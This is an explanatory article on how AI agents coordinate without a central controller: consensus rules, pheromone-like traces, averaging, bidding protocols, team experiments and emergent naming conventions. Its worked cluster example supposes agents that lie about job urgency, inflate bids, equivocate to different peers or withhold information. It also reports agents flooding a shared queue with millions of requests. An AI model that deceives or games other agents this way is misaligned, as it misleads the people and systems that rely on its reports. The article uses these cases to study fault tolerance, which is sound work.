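# How AI agents coordinate without a central controller when their signals may be false

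## What does it mean for AI agents to coordinate with no one in charge?

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, decides what to do next and does it, without a person approving each step. Many agents now run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, and engineers increasingly put several of them to work on one task. Such a group is called a multi-agent system, and its members have to coordinate their actions. In a decentralised system, no controller sees the whole and directs each agent. Each agent acts on what it observes and on what the others send or leave behind.

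A signal is anything one agent produces that another uses to make a decision, such as a message, a bid, a vote or a change to a shared file. Signals are local because each carries one agent's partial view to whichever agents receive it. They can also be false, because the sender made a mistake or stands to gain from misleading others.

Researchers studied this problem long before language models. In *Commitments and conventions* (1993), Jennings defined coordination as the process in which an agent reasons about its own actions and those it expects from others, to try to make the community act coherently. Agents need to do this when their actions depend on one another, when the group has to stay within a limit (a budget, a deadline, a fixed bandwidth), or when no single agent has the skill, resources or information for the whole job.

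This definition bases coordination on how agents reason, not on how things turn out. Jennings illustrates this with an example from the philosopher John Searle. When it starts to pour in a park, several people run to the only tree that offers shelter. They aren't coordinating, because each just wants to stay dry. If the same people were dancers whose choreography took them to the tree, their movements would be identical but coordinated. Agents can also reason carefully about each other and still collide because one is wrong about what another is doing. Coordination is therefore the attempt to achieve coherence, which means making compatible decisions in reasonable time, based on true information and in service of the common task.

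### Seven agents on one cluster

Suppose seven agents, A to G, share a computing cluster, a set of linked machines. Each works for a different research team and has one job to run this afternoon. The jobs all move data over the same network link, and if too many run in the same hour the link jams and everyone slows down. So the agents need a timetable. (*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* treats the management of shared resources as one basic type of coordination problem, alongside cases where one party produces what another consumes, or where two things have to happen at once.)

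The obvious solution is to put a central agent, called an orchestrator, in charge. It breaks a request into intermediate goals, assigns subtasks to worker agents, monitors their progress and decides whether to continue, change the plan or stop. *InconLens* (2026) describes the role this way and lists centralised designs among the most widely used in practice. The workers typically do nothing until the orchestrator calls on them. On the cluster, the orchestrator would be a scheduler. The seven agents would tell it what they need, and it would allocate the hours.

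*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) credits central orchestration with an explicit flow of data, less communication and a globally coherent plan, and recommends it where people need to see and control what the system is doing. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of channels grows in proportion to the number of agents *n* when everyone talks to a leader, and in the worst case in proportion to *n*² when everyone talks to everyone. Seven agents need 7 channels with a scheduler and up to 21 without one, while a hundred agents need 100 with a scheduler and up to 4,950 without one. A single coordinator can also make sure that only one agent at a time changes a shared file.

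Working without a central controller can also make it harder to establish who is accountable. If a job misses its deadline, the team behind it can look up what the scheduler decided. Without a scheduler, the team may find seven local decisions that each looked defensible. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) lists clear points of intervention among the benefits of a central controller, and limited accountability among the risks of doing without one. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a more specific risk, that decentralised designs may spread tasks around without making anyone responsible for the dependencies between them. If B's job needs A's output, somebody has to notice that A is late. The paper proposes a network of explicit commitments between agents, so the gap may be fixable without a central controller.

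Jennings argued against a central controller because keeping even one agent informed of everything the others do would swamp the available bandwidth, the controller would become a bottleneck, and its failure would leave the remaining agents unusable. A controller does reduce the number of channels, as counted above, but it sends all the traffic through one point. The *n*² figure is also a worst case. If each agent talks to only a few neighbours, the total grows about as slowly as it does with a leader. For language-model agents, the bottleneck is often the orchestrator itself more than the communication channels, because it can take in only so much text and reason only so well. Worker agents generally cannot see the full task, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes, so a bad division of the work at the top affects everything below it. Fixed assignments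 also make the whole team wait for its slowest member.

A leader may be faulty or hostile. In designs where the group votes on one leader's proposal per round, several bad leaders in a row delay the decision by one round each. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) cites this delay as a reason to look for leaderless designs.

Sometimes nobody can appoint a controller. A company that owns all seven agents can build them to help each other, but agents that act for different owners have different goals, and those owners may not accept a common controller. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) distinguishes agents that treat each other as tools, with a defined input and output, from agents that meet as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers it plausible that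 interactions among agents will eventually outnumber those that involve people.

Note that a scheduler would not get rid of false signals. It still has to ask each agent how urgent its job is.

### Three kinds of signal

To settle the timetable, each agent reports the load on the shared link ("80 percent"), states how urgent its own job is ("must finish today"), and announces which hour it will use ("14:00"). These three signals differ in who can check them and when.

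Any of the agents can measure the load. If six of them put it near 80 percent and G puts it at 40, the six can set G's figure aside without knowing why G sent it. Comparing readings works as long as enough of them are honest, and there are hard limits on how many false reporters any such rule can tolerate. Comparison can also fail because honest readings taken at different times will differ, and seven agents that rely on the same broken meter will agree on a wrong figure. An agent can also manipulate the load itself and report it accurately. One search company gave dedicated machines to users who kept utilisation above a certain level, and some users raised theirs by running programs that did nothing but loop, which even an accurate meter would not have revealed.

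Only G knows what would happen if its job ran tomorrow instead of today. Comparing its report with those of the other six agents can't show whether G is telling the truth, because G's job may be urgent even if all of theirs can wait. The remaining option is to make honesty G's best choice, for example by putting a price on the early hours.

G's announcement at noon states an intention, and the others can't check whether G keeps it until 14:00. Jennings, in *Coordination Techniques for Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a pledge to act also commits the resources the action needs. On the cluster, that includes an hour of the link, which the others leave free and which is lost if G doesn't turn up. Protection therefore has to come afterwards, through a record of which announcements G kept and some penalty when it breaks one. But a broken announcement may have been sincere, because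 plans can change for good reasons. Jennings pairs commitments with rules for when an agent should reconsider them, since the world and the agent's own beliefs keep changing.

One message often combines several kinds of statement. "The link is nearly full, my job can't wait, so I'm taking 14:00" contains a claim other agents can test now, a claim they cannot test, and a promise they can test at 14:00. A receiver that accepts or rejects the whole message loses information it could have kept by judging each part separately.

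### How a signal goes wrong

A misreport is a signal that does not match what its sender knows or intends. Some misreports are innocent, and some signals mislead without being misreports.

A signal can be false because of an honest error. For example, C's log shows a load of 80 percent, but C writes 40 when summarising it. Language models make mistakes like this without any motive. Mieczkowski and colleagues list fallibility among the properties that teams of language models share with computer networks, and add that one agent's wrong output can spread through the team. Measuring the load again will often correct C's figure.

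A receiver can also misread a truthful signal. If D writes "urgent" to mean today and E takes it to mean within the hour, E acts on a false belief even though D was truthful. Natural language leaves a lot of room for such misreadings, and agents now use it where older systems used fixed codes. Agents can misread behaviour too. In an example from Jennings, a robot sees a second robot heading for exit 2, concludes that it will leave that way, and chooses exit 1. But the second robot was only picking something up near exit 2 and also means to leave by exit 1. Punishing D or the second robot would not help, because neither was trying to deceive.

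An agent can also withhold information. F knows that maintenance will close the link at 15:00 but doesn't tell the others. F has said nothing false for them to contradict, and they may not be able to tell that F is holding back. Part of the mathematics in *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) relies on this ambiguity. When messages can take an unknown time to arrive, an agent cannot distinguish a silent faulty partner from a slow honest one.

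The deliberate lie is the simplest case. G's job can wait until tomorrow, and G says that it must run today.

Finally, G might tell A, B and C that it will run at 14:00 and tell D, E and F that it will run at 15:00. Computer scientists call this equivocation. Each message is believable by itself, so the receivers can discover the conflict only by comparing messages. Until they do, the two halves of the group plan around different times. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) excludes equivocation from its model by making every agent send the same message to all the others. A public board roughly guarantees this, but private channels do not. An agent that may do any of these things, in any combination, is called a Byzantine agent, and it is the worst case that designers of fault-tolerant systems plan for.

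How much the motive matters depends on how the group protects itself against false reports. A rule that discards stray load figures can treat C's slip and a lie from G alike, because both figures are wrong. Motive matters more for sanctions, because if the group punishes C for a slip, C may well decide it is safer to report less.

### Four tests of coherence

Whether the group has succeeded is not one question. Research on consensus, the problem of getting the machines in a network to settle on one value when some of them are faulty, supplies most of the tests. (An honest agent, in what follows, is one that sticks to the rules and reports what it knows. It can still be mistaken.)

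- Agreement: no two honest agents decide differently. For a timetable this means that they all work from the same one, of course, and not that they all run in the same hour.
- Validity: the decision rests on something an honest agent reported.
- Liveness: the honest agents reach a decision at all.
- Quality: the decision is a good one for the common task.

*Self-stabilizing Multivalued Consensus in Asynchronous Crash-prone Systems* (2021) groups the requirements in the usual way. Agreement and validity are "safety" properties (nothing bad happens), and termination is a "liveness" property (something good eventually happens). A group can meet some of these requirements and fail others. Suppose the agents must first settle on a load figure to plan with, the true load is 80 percent, and G is the only agent that reports falsely.

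| What happens on the cluster | Agreement | Validity | Liveness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent ignores the reports and plans with a preset 50 percent | yes | no | yes | poor |
| All settle on the 40 percent that G made up | yes | no | yes | poor |
| Three honest agents plan with an honest noon reading of 60, the other three with an honest later reading of 80 | no | yes | yes | poor |
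| The agents are still trading figures when the afternoon ends | not broken | not broken | no | no decision to judge |
| All settle in time on the honest noon reading of 60, which is out of date | yes | yes | yes | poor |

The validity test exists to rule out the preset figure. Civit and colleagues point out that agreement and termination are trivial to achieve together if everyone always picks the same predetermined value. The preset might be right on some days, but the cluster's good plan would not be based on anyone's report.

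What validity should require is less obvious. Civit and colleagues treat a validity rule as a function that takes the list of honest agents and their proposals and returns the set of decisions the group may take. A much-studied version, Strong Validity, requires that if all honest agents propose the same value, the group may decide only that value. If the six honest agents measure 78, 79, 80, 81, 82 and 83, their proposals differ, so Strong Validity permits any decision, including G's 40. It therefore offers almost no protection when measurements are noisy. Correct-Proposal Validity requires the decision to be a value that an honest agent proposed. This excludes 40 but also 80.5, the average of the six honest readings, which would be a sensible figure to plan with. Convex-Hull Validity allows any value from the lowest honest proposal to the highest, here 78 to 83. The average of all seven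 reports is 74.7, so one false report is enough to pull a simple average out of the permitted range.

All of these rules refer only to the honest agents. *Time-Free and Timer-Based Assumptions Can Be Combined to Solve Authenticated Byzantine Consensus* (2015) explains that a faulty agent can propose different values to different agents, which leaves no single "value it proposed" for a rule to refer to. As a result, only an outside observer can check validity. A knows whether it has reached a decision, but it cannot verify that the decision was valid because it does not know which of the other agents are honest.

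Berdoz and colleagues apply these tests to groups of language-model agents and separate three outcomes. Consensus is valid if all honest agents end with the same value and an honest agent proposed that value at the start. It is invalid if the group stops without meeting that condition, and there is no consensus if time runs out. They deliberately leave out the quality of the decision by giving the agents no stake in which value wins. This is a clean way to study agreement, but the agents on the cluster do have a stake in the outcome, such as G's preference for an early hour.

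That makes quality the hardest of the four to judge. All seven agents can promptly agree that G reported "must finish today", but their agreement doesn't show that the report is true. The best timetable depends on how urgent each job really is, and only G knows how urgent its own job is. If G exaggerated, the other six may wait for hours behind a job that could have run tomorrow, and they couldn't detect this from the signals they received.

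## How do local signals produce order in the whole group?

Suppose for now that all seven agents on the cluster are honest. Even when every signal is true, they jam the link if each sees that nobody has booked 14:00 and takes that hour. Agents that run on the same model are especially prone to this, because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branches of the shared code the same name.

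Even honest agents need a process that turns many partial views into compatible actions. They can leave marks in a shared environment, average their readings with their neighbours', or announce work and let others bid for it.

### Traces in a shared environment

The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word stigmergy in 1959 to describe how termites build. No termite knows the plan of the nest. One drops a ball of mud that carries a scent, which makes the next termite more likely to drop its own ball there. The heap attracts more mud as it grows, until it becomes a pillar. A lasting mark that later agents react to is called a trace. The agents that leave a trace never need to meet those that react to it.

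Around 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg, Simon Goss and their colleagues in Brussels showed how traces can settle a choice. They joined a nest of Argentine ants to a food source by a bridge with two branches. Ants lay a chemical called pheromone as they walk and tend to follow it. When the branches were equally long, the traffic split about evenly at first, and then nearly all the ants ended up on one branch, which differed from trial to trial. The researchers fitted a simple rule to this behaviour. If *A* ants have crossed on the left and *B* on the right, the next ant goes left with probability

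(20 + *A*)² / [(20 + *A*)² + (20 + *B*)²]

When one branch has had 20 crossings and the other 10, the next ant has a 64 percent chance of taking the busier branch. At 200 crossings against 100, the chance rises to 77 percent. Adding 20 to each count keeps the early choices close to random, and squaring the sums then amplifies whatever lead has arisen by chance.

When one branch was twice as long as the other, the colony usually settled on the short one, although no ant had compared them. Ants that happened to take the short branch came back sooner, so pheromone built up faster there. But when the researchers opened the short branch half an hour late, most of the ants stayed on the long one because its trail was already too strong. In terms of the four tests of coherence, the colony agreed in good time but made a poor decision.

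Software designers deal with this by making traces fade. The usual update is

new strength = (1 − ρ) × old strength + deposits

where ρ is the share of the trail that evaporates at each step. With ρ = 0.1 and a deposit of 1 per step, a new trail grows from 1 to 1.9 to 2.71 and so on, and levels off at 10, where evaporation removes exactly the 1 that arrives. (In general it levels off at the deposit divided by ρ.) If the deposits stop, the strength falls by a tenth at each step, and since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, it halves in about 7 steps.

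The value of ρ sets how fast the trail fades. At ρ = 0.01 the trail takes 69 steps to halve, so agents would keep following it long after the food had run out. At ρ = 0.5 it halves at every step, and a short lull in traffic erases the trail on a good route. On the cluster, the agents could mark each hour in which the link jammed and avoid heavily marked hours, with ρ set high enough that last month's marks fade. A false mark would count as much as a true one, because the formula treats every deposit alike.

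Language-model agents can leave more detailed traces than a scent. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes DeLM, a system that handles programming tasks with a shared log and a task queue instead of an orchestrator. When an agent learns something useful, it adds a short log entry recording either a fact with its evidence or a failed approach, and it can attach files. The queue shows who is working on what. In one run, two agents independently began tuning the same five measurements of an optical device. One saw the other's claim in the log, stopped its search and went back to a different part of the design.

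These traces persist, so an agent that finds a mistake adds an entry describing it, and the correction follows as another entry. Corrections only work if agents come back to read them. Across 720 agent runs in this system, agents copied shared files 5,237 times, and in 80 percent of the runs an agent later fetched a revised version of a file it had already copied.

Mao and colleagues also removed one feature at a time to see what the traces contributed. With the full system, two agents finished 1.54 times as fast as one agent on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 2.02 times as fast on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. When the researchers hid who was working on what, the pair became slower than a single agent (0.87 and 0.82 times its speed) because the two agents took on overlapping work and noticed too late. When direct messages replaced the log, the agents still received the information but had no shared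 record to return to, and the pair was barely faster than one agent.

### Averaging with neighbours

Traces work well for choosing between options. Agents can settle on a number, such as the load to use in planning, by averaging. Suppose agent A can talk to B, and B to C, but A and C cannot talk to each other. A reads the load as 50 percent, B as 60 and C as 70. In each round, every agent replaces its figure with the average of its own and its neighbours' figures.

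| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| After round 1 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| After round 2 | 57.5 | 60 | 62.5 |

The gap between A and C halves every round, and all three agents approach 60. A never receives a signal directly from C, but C's reading reaches A through B.

With fixed weights, this process converges on one value if a chain of two-way links connects every pair of agents and each agent gives some weight to its own figure and to each neighbour's. An average cannot fall outside the range of the figures that went into it, so the group's range cannot widen, and the highest and lowest figures move closer together as information travels along the chain. The agents may fail to agree if either condition is missing. If the link between B and C breaks permanently, A and B settle on 55 while C stays at 70. If two agents each adopt only the other's figure, they swap 50 and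 70 forever. Links can fail temporarily, as long as the links that work at some point in each stretch of, say, ten rounds together connect the whole group.

The group may not converge on the plain average of the readings. Suppose B had read 90 instead of 60. The mean of 50, 90 and 70 is 70, but the group would converge on about 72.9. B has two neighbours, so its reading enters more averages, and the three readings count in the ratio 2:3:2. Agents can correct this by moving a third of the way towards each neighbour. For each pair of neighbours, this raises one value by as much as it lowers the other, so the total stays the same and the group converges on 70.

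With honest agents, the result always lies between the lowest and highest readings, as Convex-Hull Validity requires. The guarantee depends on every agent following the rule, since the others will eventually converge to the figure of a single agent that never changes its own. Averaging can also be slow. When agents are connected in a long line, the number of rounds grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, and if the load changes in the meantime, the group will agree on an outdated figure.

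This guarantee does not automatically apply to groups of language models. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reports coordination tests with 4 to 100 agents that could talk only to their direct neighbours. The agents reached consensus consistently only when every agent was directly connected to every other. This result is consistent with the mathematics, which covers agents that apply one numerical rule for as many rounds as it takes. Agents that discuss a problem in prose don't follow such a rule unless someone builds it in.

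### Announcements, bids and conditional plans

Averaging lets the agents work out how full the link is, but not who should do what. The classic method for that is the Contract Net protocol, which the computer scientist Reid Smith published in 1980. Suppose A's job needs a large dataset cleaned first and A has no time to do it. A announces the task to the others, stating what it involves, what a bid should contain and when bidding closes. Each of the others decides whether to bid based on its own workload. C offers to finish in 40 minutes and E in 25, so A awards the task to E, which does the work and reports back. E may also split the task and announce part of it, so an agent can be the contractor for one task and the manager of another.

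The protocol lets agents use local knowledge without collecting it in one place. A learns only how long the others would take to do this task, not how busy they are in general. With seven agents, assigning one task takes 6 announcements, up to 6 bids and an award, which is too many messages for a two-minute job. E may also commit to this task just before another arrives that only E can do. And A has to trust the bids, because E could promise 25 minutes knowing that it needs 60.

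DeLM uses a variant without bids, in which the first agent to claim a task gets it. This avoids the work of comparing agents but doesn't try to find the one best suited to the task.

A bid or an announcement gives one decision under present conditions. Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol*, propose that agents also share "sensitivities", statements of how their decision would change if conditions changed. A firm in a supply chain might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10 percent, or 5 fewer if its supplier gained capacity. On the cluster, G might write "14:00, but I'd move to 16:00 if the link goes above 80 percent."

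Each agent in this protocol keeps a small set of planning figures, such as a target inventory. In every round it does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' latest decisions and sensitivities.
2. It makes its own decision and states its own sensitivity, based on its planning figures and private constraints.
3. It combines the neighbours' sensitivities into a suggested change and moves its planning figures in that direction. The combining can be a numerical formula or a language model that summarises the texts.
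4. If the whole group needs one answer, everyone adopts the median of the planning figures.

Chopra and colleagues tested it on the Beer Game, a standard exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each see only their own stock and their neighbour's orders. Deliveries take time, so a small rise in demand tends to cause ever larger swings further up the chain. In their test, customer demand doubled in round 4. Agents that shared their orders and reasons had a total cost of $7,300 and took more than ten rounds to settle. With sensitivities, the cost was $4,251, or 41.8 percent less, and orders settled within three or four rounds. A supplier has less reason to overreact to a spike if it knows that its customer considers the spike temporary.

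In a second test, 20 agents had to agree on a time and a price for a film outing. When they shared sensitivities, 70 to 75 percent of them agreed even after the researchers removed 60 percent of the links, although this took nine rounds instead of four. When they didn't, agreement never passed 35 percent. In a third test, 12 fishing companies had a reason to overfish. Sharing sensitivities kept the stock viable for two seasons longer but did not stop its decline.

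These results come from three to five trials per setting with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. Step 4 also isn't local, because its median draws on every agent in the group. The most important limitation is that Chopra and colleagues assume cooperative agents and leave misreported sensitivities to future work. A sensitivity is harder to check than an ordinary announcement. For example, if the link never goes above 80 percent, nobody finds out whether G would have moved.

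Agents that plan around each other need some signal of what the others intend to do. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) describes a test in which several agents each planned routes for some of nine robots. When the researchers withheld the other agents' routes and the collision reports, all nine robots still reached their goals on the first map, but every run left between one and five collisions, all between robots that belonged to different agents.

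### What groups without a controller achieve

Anthropic has tried such groups on larger work. In one case, it gave each of 45 agents a virtual machine, access to a common forum and the same instruction to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. No one assigned the agents places to look. They reviewed each other's findings, but a separate arbiter agent decided centrally which ones were new and valid.

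The group, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 vulnerabilities while generating 27 million tokens (the word fragments that language models write in), or about ten per million tokens. Independent agents that each searched an assigned section of code found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. These rates aren't directly comparable because roughly half of the group's findings lay outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. Inside those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient.

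The forum may therefore have helped less than the freedom to search where flaws were easy to find. Testing a third set of agents that could search freely but not communicate would have separated the two effects. There is some evidence that agents in the group did coordinate, since they built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw. However, the group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens.

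In that search, one agent's mistake did little harm to the others. Anthropic's second experiment made the agents depend on each other. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository, again with a forum. To change the code, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it into the main version. Anthropic counted the pull requests the agents merged and measured how much they worked in files that others had also written.

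The merge rate alone is a poor measure of coordination, because agents can raise it by avoiding each other. Groups running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked in the same files. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but left most of them unmerged, often because the changes conflicted. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but the typical agent did so by keeping to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 groups worked in shared files and had a high merge rate.

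The experiment also tested central control. Some groups received only an instruction to form teams, some a list of roles, and some a designated "CEO" whose assignments the others had to take. According to Anthropic, these differences hardly mattered. The choice of model mattered much more. But all the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and a pace too fast for humans to follow, so the result may only show that appointing a leader doesn't help when agents can't yet do the task well.

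### Centralised and decentralised teams compared

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared the designs more systematically. They ran 260 configurations across six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets. The centralised teams had an orchestrator. In the decentralised teams, every agent debated with every other over several rounds. In another type of team, the agents did not communicate, and a program joined their outputs together. The figures give each team's score relative to a single agent's.

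| Task | Orchestrator | Debate among all | No communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Web research | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | −50% | −42% | −70% |

On these four tasks, the kind of task mattered most, and whether the agents communicated mattered more than whether one of them was in charge. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another searches the news. Crafting an item takes about three steps in a fixed order, and the teams used their budget to divide work that one agent could have done alone. On a set of command-line tasks, though, the orchestrated teams did 19 percent worse than a single agent, while teams without communication did slightly better than a single agent.

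The orchestrator's one clear advantage was that it limited the extra work caused by coordination failures. Kim and colleagues estimated from the agents' logs that these failures multiplied the work by 17.2 for agents that didn't communicate and by 4.4 for centralised teams, where the orchestrator checked results before passing them on. The effect on final results was much smaller. The teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

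Debate among all agents is an expensive way to do without a controller, and not the only one. DeLM, which uses a shared log, did better against an orchestrator on newer models. On ten long command-line tasks with GPT-6 Astra, Mao and colleagues report 85 percent accuracy for two DeLM agents and 72 percent for OpenAI's coding program Codex with a main agent directing subagents. DeLM also cost about half as much per task ($13.65 against $25.80). With Claude Opus 5.5, DeLM scored 93 percent and Anthropic's Claude Code with subagents scored 80 percent. In one logged task, Claude Code's main agent spent 73 percent of the time waiting for its subagents.

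Ten tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose long ones, where coordination can help most. The 85 percent result had a standard deviation of 13 points over three runs. The widest gap was on a set of software-engineering tasks, where Claude Code scored 50 percent with subagents and 72 percent alone, while two DeLM agents scored 88 percent. Many of the subagent failures happened because Claude Code shuts down subagents after ten minutes of idle waiting, which is a flaw in one product and weak evidence about orchestration in general. On the command-line tasks, going from two DeLM agents to four made the system faster but lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, because each agent then relied more on parts it hadn't built.

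A group can be partly centralised. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of central control in 15 steps, using the same model and the same five agents throughout. At one end, a controller planned, assigned and reviewed everything. At the other, whichever agent held a task decided whether to do it, split it or pass it on. The gaps between the two extremes were large, but which one did better depended on the task. The controller scored 22 percent on one collection of reasoning puzzles, where the decentralised agents scored 95, but it led by 62 to 48 on a competition-mathematics set.

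In five of six cases, a setting between the extremes scored highest, but Peng and colleagues don't claim that a mixture is best. In one of the five, the best setting sent every piece of work to the decentralised agents, and in another it sent nearly every piece to the controller. All the intermediate settings used a coordinator that first broke the request into pieces, and that step may account for part of the gain.

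*DynaHMRC* (2026) reports a case in which a central planner misjudged a robot team's progress and left every robot idle. In a decentralised team, one member's wrong belief would not have stopped all the others so directly, though it can still spread if they copy it.

### Agents trained to work together

Most of these agents learned to work alone before someone put them in a team. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that, according to OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, the company now trains its models partly in environments with other agents, where they can message each other and have an incentive to reach goals together. Brown described this training as very hard. Earlier models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning.

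OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once for its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But Brown said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, and that the company hadn't run the comparison because of its cost. He said he would give the multi-agent approach less than a tenth of the credit. Similarly, in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5, the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten, according to Understanding AI. A group of 100 was well ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up given more time.

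Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, describes such diminishing returns with a parameter λ that economists use for human teams. In the usual form of the model, *N* workers make progress as fast as *N*^λ workers who never get in each other's way. Ord estimates that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A hundred agents would then do the work of 10 to 25.

It is less settled whether a team achieves more than one agent could with the same resources. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) reports a team that made one program 2.13 times as fast for $300, while a single agent made it 1.65 times as fast. On another program, the two performed almost equally well. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), one team of ten agents beat the best of ten separate agents on 8 of 12 tasks. Beyond a certain size, though, starting another team worked better than enlarging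 the existing one.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published account of joint training. Each team has a CEO agent and up to eight specialists, all copies of one model, which communicate through a message board. Training rewards every agent for the team's result, without estimating each agent's contribution. After training, a full team beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. A single agent given as many tokens as the team achieved about four-fifths of that gain, but the team reached similar scores in about a third of the time.

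The training itself seems to matter. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same organisation, each scored lower on 12 of the 16 benchmarks than it did alone. The trained teams also became more hierarchical over time. On software projects, the share of hired agents in a lead role rose from about 1 percent to 11 percent, apparently because leads reduced the effort of keeping everyone informed. Because the agents share a reward, they have little reason to mislead their teammates, so honesty is a more reasonable assumption here than for seven agents that work for seven different research teams.

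## What happens when agents read the same signal differently?

Agents that average readings or compare bids must interpret a figure such as "80 percent" or "25 minutes" the same way. The signal itself doesn't ensure this. The word "urgent" doesn't specify a deadline, and a red flag on a shared board could mean that the link is full or that it is free. A signal gets its meaning from a convention, a way of reading it that works for each agent because the others read it the same way.

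### Two conventions that work equally well

David Lewis described the simplest case in *Convention* (1969). Suppose A can see whether the link is free or busy, but B can't. A raises a blue or a red flag, and B then runs its job or waits. Both want B to run when the link is free and wait when it is busy, so A has no reason to lie. With two states, two signals and two acts, there are two perfect solutions, because blue can mean free and red busy, or the reverse.

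| | Link free | Link busy |
|---|---|---|
| Convention 1 | A raises blue, B runs | A raises red, B waits |
| Convention 2 | A raises red, B runs | A raises blue, B waits |

Neither convention is better than the other. But if A follows convention 1 and B follows convention 2, B waits whenever the link is free and runs whenever it is busy. They fail every time, although A never sends a false signal. If the link is free half the time, B would do better to ignore the flag, because it would then be right half the time. If both agents notice the problem and switch conventions at the same time, they still fail because their conventions still differ.

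In a larger group, an agent succeeds more often by joining the majority. Suppose a share *p* of the agents follows convention 1 and agents meet at random. An agent that follows convention 1 then succeeds with probability *p*, and one that follows convention 2 succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.6, agents in the minority have a reason to switch, and each switch makes the majority larger.

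For Lewis, a convention lasts because everyone expects the others to keep to it. Another philosopher, Brian Skyrms, showed that agents can arrive at one without those expectations, just by repeating what worked. For example, A has an urn for each state of the link, and each urn starts with one blue and one red ball. A draws from the urn for the state it sees and raises a flag of that ball's colour. B has an urn for each flag colour, and each starts with one ball marked "run" and one marked "wait". B draws from the urn for the colour it sees and does what is marked on the ball. Both then return their balls, and if B acted correctly, each adds another of the same kind.

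Suppose the link is free, A draws blue and B draws "run". The next time the link is free, A will raise blue and B will respond to blue by running, each with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, so the chance of repeating the success rises from 1/4 to 4/9. In 2009 Skyrms and three co-authors proved that, with two equally likely states, this process ends in one of the two conventions with probability 1, and which one depends on early luck. With more states, or with one state much more common than the other, the agents can get stuck on signals from which B can learn only part of what A sees.

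### Groups of language models form conventions too

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used a naming game to test whether language models can coordinate without a central controller. In a naming game, agents have to settle on a name, and any name will do. In each step, two of 24 agents each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five encounters, but the instructions never mentioned that it belonged to a group.

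The groups still agreed on one letter with all four models tested (three versions of Meta's Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Three of the models needed about 15 rounds, with each agent getting roughly one turn per round. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed on one letter.

A bias helped determine which letter won. When the list contained only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M 5,079 times out of 10,000, about what chance would give. But all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. The bias appeared in the third encounter. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, went back to M 85 percent of the time. With the letters reversed, it went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. This asymmetry grew as agents met others that already favoured M. Testing one agent at a time would have missed it, since an agent with no history shows no preference.

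The bias varied in strength. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs, and 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn settled conventions. They added committed agents, which always used the other letter, and looked for the smallest number of them that made everyone switch.

| Model | Share needed to overturn M | Share needed to overturn Q |
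|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 12.5% (6 of 48) | 2% (1 of 48) |
| Llama 3.1 | 42% (10 of 24) | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% (5 of 24) | 21% (5 of 24) |
| Llama 2 | 67% (16 of 24) | 46% (11 of 24) |

In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 percent. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without outside pressure, while Llama 2 groups gave up M only when the agents opposing it outnumbered the rest. The Llama 3 figures aren't strictly comparable with the others because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three encounters and their groups were twice as large.

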